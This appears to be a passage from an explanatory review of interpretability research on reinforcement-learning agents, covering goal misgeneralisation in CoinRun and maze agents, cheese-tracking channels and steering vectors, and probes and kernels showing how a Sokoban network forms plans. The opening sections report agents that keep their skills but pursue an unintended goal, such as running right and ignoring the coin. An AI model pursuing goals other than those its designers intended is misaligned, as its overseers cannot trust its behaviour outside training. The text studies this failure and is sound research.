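An agent with a feature that detects coins may not be trying to reach them. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, and Hilton and colleagues warned that the network could base its value estimate on either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels, then tested them with the coin placed elsewhere. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

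In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the reward favoured neither. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training then tends to produce whichever is easier to learn. When they placed the coin at a random position in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

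How often the agent gets the coin can be a misleading measure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13 per cent of the displaced coins, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent that a baseline agent collected. The standard agent could have collected more because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its path τ is, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies, or "devices":

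p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) > p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The sums run over possible reward functions R and possible policies d, and η gives each its prior weight. In a small grid world, the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed. The sums become intractable in larger environments. The test considers only behaviour, so a "goal" in this sense is a pattern in what the agent does.

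A single network's policy and value estimate can fit different goals. Langosco and colleagues ended a CoinRun level with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent passed through it in all 114 cases and kept going right, although the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The policy was therefore consistent with a goal of going right, and the value estimate with a goal of reaching the wall.

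It is hard to predict which feature of a target an agent will generalise from. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their maze agents. They trained 108 agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. What an agent learned to seek in the first stage of training still influenced its choices after the second.

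More varied training helps only if it includes situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the agent's worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the return it earns and the best return possible. An agent that only runs right has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so this objective gives weight to such levels even when they are rare. The paper proves that approximately minimising the worst regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, which can persist when training approximately maximises average return. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

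### When the maze agent goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. For the first agent, the cheese was always in the top-right corner square. For the second, it was somewhere in the top-right two-by-two region, and so on up to 15 by 15. Agents trained with a small region tended to head for the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a similar tendency to move towards the top right in a maze-trained network.

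*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of the agent trained with the five-by-five region. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the cheese could be on any free square in that region, going to the corner would not always have earned the reward, so the network needed a way to locate the cheese. In new mazes the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

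To find out what decides whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues looked at the decision square, where the paths to the two separate. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and discarded those with no such square or with cheese in the training region, leaving 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The greater each distance, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

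The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is surprising, because only the number of steps should affect an agent that maximises discounted reward. The evidence is weak for Mini and colleagues' interpretation that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close. Dropping this distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, while dropping the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers it to 75.9 per cent. The coefficient for the straight-line distance is zero or positive in 4 of the 13 agents they compared. It is also positive in their regression on six distances, although they describe its sign as stable.

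Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals depending on the context. The regression alone can't establish that, because a single rule such as "head for the corner unless cheese is nearby" would lead to similar choices.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with positive activations at the cheese's location. When they moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it. Channel 55 is their main example.

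They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should often change the agent's choice when the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, and never when it is in the same place. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The network therefore uses the location, but the channels probably also carry something else that affects its choices, since some changed even when the locations matched.

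A second test gave weaker results. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square, and included 11 randomly chosen channels as a control:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters only for the tracking channels, as predicted. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing these channels disturbs the agent more than replacing random channels does, which wouldn't happen if they carried only its location. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour, and that averaging over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

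### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues next changed one of 32,768 activations. They chose a location in channel 55, set the activation there to +5.5, and let the network finish its computation as usual. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze, though this did not work for every location.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and computed a normalised path probability for each target square. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the shortest path:

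P_path = ( π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}) )^(1/t)

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average step probability of 0.647 along paths to the target, taken over all target squares. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. These figures describe individual steps, so they are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3 per cent of the time, and at 0.695 only 2.6 per cent. These percentages don't count runs in which the agent pauses or takes a wrong turn, though it may still reach the target in those runs.

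The edits worked best for targets near the usual route from the start to the top-right corner, and less well in larger mazes. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. The similar result for buzzsaws in CoinRun makes this plausible, but the advantage of real cheese doesn't prove it, because the edits may imitate cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in the 11 channels, while the edits set a single number in each, at a strength tuned by hand.

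### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Steering offers a way to change the agent's behaviour without choosing channels. For a given maze, Mini and colleagues computed a cheese vector from two passes through the network, with the agent at its starting square both times:

v_cheese = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

Here h stands for all 32,768 activations of the layer. Subtracting the vector at the starting square gives the activations for a maze without cheese, so we would expect it to work there. The researchers also subtracted the same vector at every other square, where the result need not match the activations for a maze without cheese. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. The agent often behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector instead had no effect on cheese-seeking.

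A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. The vector therefore seems to represent something closer to "cheese at this location" than a general desire for cheese, which would presumably not depend on where the cheese was.

The top-right vector comes from a different pair of mazes. Turner, who supervised the project, opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of an ordinary maze, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go all the way to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Doubling or halving the vector sometimes changed the strength of the effect, and multiplying it by 10 or 20 could make the agent's choices break down. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced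 both effects.

The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily, perhaps because the corner is in much the same place each time, but it sometimes failed. In one maze, a transferred vector made the agent go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. In another case, a vector from a small maze led the agent to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes have padding around them, so their top-right corner is probably nearer the middle of the image. If that explains the second failure, this vector also represents a location rather than a general concept of a corner.

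Turner repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the other 14 agents. It worked on every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the two-by-two agent, which rarely did. The technique therefore works on more than one network, but all of these agents share an architecture and a task.

### A goal or a detected object

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as a representation of a goal, but the channels might instead record where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there. Redirecting the agent doesn't show which description is right, because false information about the cheese's location and a new goal would both send it to the same square. Similarly, holding an ice cube against a thermostat's sensor turns the heating on, just as raising the temperature setting does.

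Several results fit a detected object better than a goal. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the channels marked the distant location, but the agent went to the corner anyway, as it often does with real cheese that far away. So something other than these channels must help decide whether the agent goes to the location they mark. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, while adding it does nothing. The lack of effect from adding it makes sense if the network already detects the cheese, but is harder to explain if the vector controls how strongly the agent seeks it.

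The channels arguably represent a goal, because a marked location attracts the agent even when no cheese is there. A goal inside a network has to consist of activations and weights that produce this kind of behaviour, and it may be a mistake to look for motivation as a further ingredient. The lamp channel in the lamp room is both a record of the lamp and the agent's target, and the two are hard to distinguish when an agent has only one object to seek. Even so, "target location" is a safer description of the cheese channels than "goal", because they specify a place the agent may go, and the experiments don't show how the network weighs that place against the corner. Mini and colleagues also didn't work out from the weights how later layers turn a marked location into a sequence of steps.

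An agent with several possible targets allows a better test. The Heist agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a test maze without locks, in which the agent could go to any of the four objects first. It went to the blue key 93 per cent of the time. When the experimenters added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went to the green key 94 per cent of the time, and when they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key 52 per cent of the time. Neither edit specified a location, yet the agent still found its way. Steering vectors like those from the cheese experiments were much less effective here.

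The effect probably depends on regions of strongly negative activation, which cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. After the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise towards zero. Adding a constant to the whole layer may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key. In another experiment, the researchers set the activations to zero in every region except one, and the agent went to the remaining region every time. Setting a region to zero in just 13 of the layer's 32 channels kept the agent out of it, whatever object was there.

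These channels seem closer to a goal than the cheese channels do, since they mark where the agent still has to go regardless of which object is there. But a key disappears from the maze when the agent collects it, so a network that only detected the remaining objects would show much the same change. A probe identified the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy from one layer of the network, but this result has the same problem, because the next target can be inferred from the keys still in the maze. To tell whether the channels track goals or only objects, an experimenter would need to leave an object in view after it has stopped being useful and check whether the channels stop marking it.

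## Evidence that a Sokoban agent plans

Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Researchers often use it to test planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams, with one researcher in common, have looked for plans inside a Sokoban agent that has no built-in way to predict the effects of its moves.

### The game and the network

The board has eight by eight playable squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. When the player steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. Other mistakes are harder to foresee. For example, pushing a box onto the nearest target may block the only corridor to another box. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes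 onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent's network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional recurrent layer, and part of its hidden state, the cell state, is designed to hold information over many time steps. The most-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs all three of them three times before each move:

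s_{t,0} = s_{t−1}

s_{t,n} = f( i_t, s_{t,n−1} ) for n = 1, 2, 3

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the board at step *t*, s is the hidden state of all three layers, and f is one pass through those layers, with the same weights each time. The network therefore runs nine layers of computation before each move, and it carries its hidden state over to the next move. Each layer has 32 channels, so its cell state holds 32 numbers for each square. Guez and colleagues did not give the network a model of the game or a search procedure, and they trained it with a policy-gradient method.

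### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. To test the use of time, the researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. These "thinking steps" improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped hidden state did not improve with the extra steps.

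In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their own DRC(3,3) agent sometimes takes extra time unprompted by walking in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually went on to follow the path it would have taken anyway. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their looping with standing still, but spent about as many steps on the two together. Most of the loops therefore seem to be a learned way of getting extra computation, and not simply a sign that the agent is lost.

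Neither finding proves that the agent plans. Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so a network may need several passes to take account of the whole board. Suppose a network never selected a sequence of moves, but only marked squares where a box would get stuck or block a corridor, then chose each move by a simple rule. It too would play better with more passes, and training might teach it to walk in circles until it had finished marking.

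### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. In their account, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually also require planning to use an explicit model of the environment, which would rule out model-free agents by definition. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and allow the agent to predict consequences in any way. Their definition is still stricter than a behavioural one because it depends on what happens inside the network.

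Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. An agent could therefore store and follow a plan without having compared it with any alternative.

### Decoding a map of future moves

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and guessed that it would store its plan as a map. They gave every square of the board two labels. The first is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode ended.

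Their smallest probe takes the 32 cell-state numbers at one square and predicts one of five labels. It has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which leaves little room for working out a route by itself. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could score well on plain accuracy by always giving it. They therefore used the F1 score:

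F1 = 2 × precision × recall / ( precision + recall )

For the label "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "up" squares that the probe labels "up". The table shows the average F1 over the five labels for the network's final layer.

| Input to the probe | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Cell state, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
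| Cell state, three-by-three patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw observation, three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Widening the patch of the board given to each probe helps the raw-observation probe far more than the cell-state probe, so the network stores most of what it represents about a square at that square. The raw-observation probe is a weak baseline, though, because a linear probe given one small patch of the board cannot trace a route to a distant target. The gap between the two probes shows that the network has done most of the computation needed to predict its own behaviour, but not that it uses the result.

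A plan could also be a timetable of moves, such as "left now, left in two steps, up in three". Bush and colleagues tested for this with linear probes that took in a whole layer and had 10,240 weights. The probes did only slightly better than the baseline, so the network apparently doesn't store its plan that way, or at least not in a form a linear probe can read.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on hard levels, a similar probe predicts at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps in advance. By comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 steps. The map contains directions but not times, so a correct prediction shows only that the network already represents which way a box will leave a square.

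The plan also develops while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues forced five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and decoded the map after each one. The F1 score rose over the passes in all three layers. This score measures how well the map matches what the agent does later, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad route, although Bush and colleagues treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. The levels that the agent solves only with thinking time are better evidence that the plan improves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that on these levels, without that time, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

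### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether it guides the agent. They designed 25 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected each design to produce 200 levels of each type. Without edits to the map, the agent takes the shorter option.

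The researchers edited the cell state at chosen squares by adding a probe's weight vector for a label. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

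| Layer edited | Agent routes, probe vectors | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes, probe vectors | Box routes, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Final | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent-route result is less decisive than it looks. The 27.8 per cent success rate for random vectors is an average over five sets, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels. The edit disturbs every square of the short route, and because there is only one other route, disturbance alone may sometimes be enough to make the agent take it. Leaving out the "never" vectors also reduced success much more for agent routes than for box routes. The final-layer result for boxes is stronger evidence, because random vectors hardly ever worked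 there.

Mere damage is an unlikely explanation, because a further experiment made the agent play better, which random damage would rarely do. It used another 200 levels, in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps but the vast majority with them. Bush and colleagues then skipped the thinking steps and added a vector for stepping into the corridor, or one for pushing the box out of the way. With a suitable layer and strength, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed.

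Taufeeque and colleagues object that these are toy levels. They ran their own test on 24,000 data points from the hard levels, with an edit that changes the activations as little as possible while raising the probe's output for the chosen direction to at least α:

h̃ = h + max( 0, α − h · p ) p / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weight vector for that direction. The researchers also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. Edits to the box map produced the chosen push 49.3 per cent of the time. In many of the failures, the chosen push would have got a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own moves, the two rates were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

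The low figures for the agent's moves seem to conflict with the 98.8 per cent on the handmade levels. A likely reason for the difference is that the agent's path usually follows from where it has to push the boxes. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that the channels for the agent's own movement affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. In the handmade levels, the agent doesn't push any boxes on the edited part of the route. The box map is therefore the better candidate for the plan, and its influence on behaviour is well established.

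Bush and colleagues also studied the network during training. They saved a copy after every million steps for the first 50 million, trained new probes on each copy, and counted how many more medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. Copies with more accurate maps gained more from thinking. This is weaker evidence of planning than the edits, because many abilities improve together early in training. The relationship also doesn't hold in some other networks. A DRC with one layer and nine passes has a decodable map that the researchers could edit to steer it, but thinking steps let it solve only 0.8 per cent more medium-difficulty levels.

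### Whether the agent evaluates its plans

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples, while the evidence that it forms plans and is guided by them is largely quantitative. In one handmade level, the decoded plan is at first to push a box down a short corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box. A few passes later, the plan is to push the box along a longer route. In another level, the agent at first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then changes the plan for one of them. Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during an episode. When they added a wall that blocked the planned route, the plan switched to another in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three examples out of five. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

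These episodes show plans changing for the better, but not how often this happens or what causes it. In one experiment, Bush and colleagues built 80 corridor levels like those above for each of several corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without thinking, but needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. The decoded maps show a path growing backwards from the far end, and the first move changes once the path reaches the entrance. That fits a search that takes longer in longer corridors. But any computation that passes information from square to square would also take longer, so the delay alone can't show that the network compares alternatives.

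Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a comparison and didn't find one. The network's overall estimate of its return is easy to decode, but they found no separate values for competing plans. The thinking time that a level requires was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their sense. They also describe a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, the conflict that it resolved in the example from Bush and colleagues.

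The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A network that drops a route blocked by an obstacle is evaluating the route in a limited sense, because it detects that the route won't work. This may satisfy the second condition. Choosing the best of several workable plans would require more, and nobody has shown that the agent does this. Decoded maps alone can't show how the agent revises its plan, so Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the kernels that extend and prune it.

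### How much the grid helps

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well. Its hidden state has a position for every square of the board, and its convolutions connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box from one square to the next. A rule for extending a route by one square can therefore work anywhere on the board. Guez and colleagues also tested recurrent networks whose hidden state had no grid. One with three layers and three passes per move solved only 74 per cent of ordinary levels. A smaller one, with one layer and one pass, was the network that gained nothing from thinking steps.

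If the DRC has learned a rule for extending routes, that rule should work on boards of other sizes. The recurrent layers accept a board of any size, but the layers that choose the final move do not. Taufeeque and colleagues kept the recurrent layers unchanged, replaced the final layers with probes that predict the next action at every square, and combined the predictions. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, including some with three to four times the area. It solved 221 of 486 levels from the same collections that were no larger than its training boards. On a simple zigzag course, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on anything larger, however much time it had to compute.

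This kind of planning does not require recurrence. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory, with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's moves up to about the sixteenth, so the network may compute where the boxes should go first. Editing the map also steered this agent, most reliably in the first block. Taufeeque and colleagues also decoded future box pushes from a ResNet, which must recompute its plan at every move. But every block of these networks preserves the board's grid, so comparing them with recurrent agents does not show how much the grid matters.

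The only check on another game is preliminary. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the map of agent moves they had decoded in Sokoban. Decoding only the next 16 steps worked better, though the scores were still fairly low. They suspect that the agent plans as far as a nearby pill or an edible ghost, so a fixed number of steps only roughly matches what the network stores. They don't report editing this map to test whether it guides the agent. Mini PacMan is also a grid game, and they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

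The grid helps researchers as well as the network. Because of it, the researchers knew where to look for information about each square, and 160 weights were enough to read it. Without a grid, they would first have to guess how a plan might be laid out.

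## How the Sokoban network builds and revises its plan

The decoded maps show the plan growing and changing from pass to pass, but they don't show which weights cause this. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the kernels of a DRC(3,3) network and worked out how it starts a route, extends it, cuts it back from a dead end and selects one route when several are possible.

### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels in the network's three layers and grouped them by what their activations mark on the board.

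| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will step in one particular direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Future moves in several directions |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
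| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right when a box is on that square. A probe has to combine many channels to decode a move, but a researcher can read moves directly from a single-direction path channel. In many channels, the activations are offset from the board by a square or two, so the researchers had to work out each offset first.

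The researchers checked the labels by predicting each channel's activations from five features of the current board and twelve features of later moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 using the current board alone. For the combined channels, which make up nearly half of the path channels, the correlation was only 0.48, and the researchers' notes describe some of these channels as unclear. The total of 59 path channels is therefore less certain than the labels of the 20 box channels.

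Taufeeque and colleagues then ablated the state stored in one group of channels at a time. Ablating the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, while ablating the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Ablating more channels would normally do more damage, so they also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. Most of the difference is therefore not due to the number of channels. But as with the transistors in the microprocessor, a large drop doesn't confirm that the labels are correct.

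### How a route grows

A route starts in the encoder kernels, which connect the picture of the board to the path channels. The kernels for the "box right" channel activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, because a box moving right would reach the target from that side. These kernels therefore make the network start building the route from both ends at once, a pattern Bush and colleagues had already noticed in their decoded maps.

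Plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments. They connect path channels to one another, and most of their weight lies to one side of the centre, so they copy an activation to a neighbouring square, whereas the copying kernel in the lamp room leaves it in place. One kernel extends a "box right" fragment to the right, away from the box, and another extends it to the left, away from the target. Turn kernels pass an activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route bend. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

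Each convolution reaches only the neighbouring squares, but the network has several channels for each direction, spread over its three layers, so a route can grow by several squares before the agent makes a move. On a 20 by 20 board, route fragments grew to between 7 and 10 squares within the first four steps.

The encoder kernels and the object channels stop a route from growing through walls or past its target. They add negative numbers at those places, which cancel the activation spreading from the neighbouring square.

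### A corridor of five squares

The following corridor is an invented illustration, and its arithmetic is much simpler than the network's. A box stands on square 1, with room behind it for the agent, and the target is on square 5. A single "box right" channel starts with a 1 on the box's square and a 1 on square 4, from which the last push has to come. On every pass, each square gets a new value:

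a_new(i) = a(i − 1) + a(i) + a(i + 1) − o(i), limited to the range from −2 to 1

The term a(i − 1) extends the route forwards from the box, and a(i + 1) extends it backwards from the target. The obstacle term o is 1 on the target's square, 3 on a wall and 0 elsewhere. The table first shows the open corridor, then the same corridor with a wall on square 3.

| | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
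|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open, pass 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocked, start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocked, pass 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocked, pass 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Blocked, pass 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Blocked, pass 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the open corridor, the two fragments meet after one pass, and further passes change nothing. A plan built from the box alone would have taken three passes. The target's square stays at 0 because the obstacle term cancels the 1 that arrives from square 4.

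In the blocked corridor, the box's fragment also grows at first. The wall then produces a −2, and the term that extends routes backwards carries this negative number towards the box one square at a time. By the fourth pass, the plan to push right is gone. The network removes it with the same weights it uses to build routes.

Suppose a second route leads down from the box's square. A "box down" channel marks this route, and it and the "box right" channel inhibit each other wherever they overlap. As long as the "box right" channel has a 1 on the box's square, it suppresses the "box down" channel there. From the fourth pass on, this suppression is gone, and the "box down" activations can grow.

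In the real network, kernels don't add to a channel directly. They feed several gates, whose outputs the network multiplies together. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a simplified formula captures most of this:

h ≈ o · tanh( μ + i · j )

Here h is the channel's new activation; i, j and o are the gates; and μ is an average contribution from the cell state. A wall can therefore turn an activation negative by making o negative.

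### Dead ends and competing routes

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate the pruning on a 20-by-20 level with a misleading branch. The network extends a route backwards from the target and reaches a junction. It continues straight there because the kernels for going straight are stronger. The route turns at one wall and runs into another. Negative activations then travel back along the route and weaken the plan at the junction, until the other branch takes over and joins the fragment that started at the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went through the wall.

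Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit on 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a plan had lost more than half of its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. In channels that store moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases. In channels for the next 10 steps or so, the figure was only 48.9 per cent. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activations in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions. That is plausible, but the evidence for pruning is still strong mainly for moves further ahead.

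The directions compete in the short-term channels, where they inhibit one another on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, both are active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppresses the other within two steps. If the kernels between the two directions are set to zero, both stay active, so the network needs those kernels to choose between them. The long-term channels do not compete this way, so the network can store two pushes for the same square. For example, the agent may need to push a box right from a square now and push a box down from it later. The long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, then passes it to a short-term channel.

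The network then turns the box routes into moves. To push a box down, the agent must be on the square above it, so one set of kernels copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent-movement channels also extend routes from the agent to a box. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's square and spread it over the whole grid, from where it reaches the network's last layers. After the move, the kernels that detect the agent and the boxes in the new picture cancel the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

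### Why channels beat probes

If the labels are right, editing a path channel should redirect the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make it take a different action by editing the box and agent channels together, and succeeded in 88.1 per cent of cases. Box channels alone succeeded in 86.3 per cent, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for the box probes of the 2024 study. The difference was larger for the agent's own moves, where the agent channels scored 53.2 per cent and the agent probes 20.7 per cent. These probe scores come from the more generous count, which allowed any of three directions.

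As in the two-unit network, a probe may put weight on activations that the network hardly uses. The probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 took 192 numbers per square as input, half from the cell state and half from the ConvLSTM's output h. The two halves look very similar, but the network depends much more on h. When the researchers replaced the cell state carried over from the previous step with its average, performance fell by 21.28 per cent. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels. The penalty they used in training the probes keeps the number of weights low, but it doesn't steer them towards the half that the network depends on more.

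Agent probes probably have another weakness. Whenever the agent pushes a box, the box and agent channels contain the same move, so a probe can predict many of the agent's steps from either group. An edit along the probe's direction then spreads over both. The offsets between channels and board may also contribute, because a probe for one square receives some activations about the square next to it.

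Probe edits also changed the activations at only one square, while the rest of the network still contained the old plan. Better probes would not fix this weakness. Taufeeque and colleagues noted in 2024 that when they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

### Predictions from the kernels

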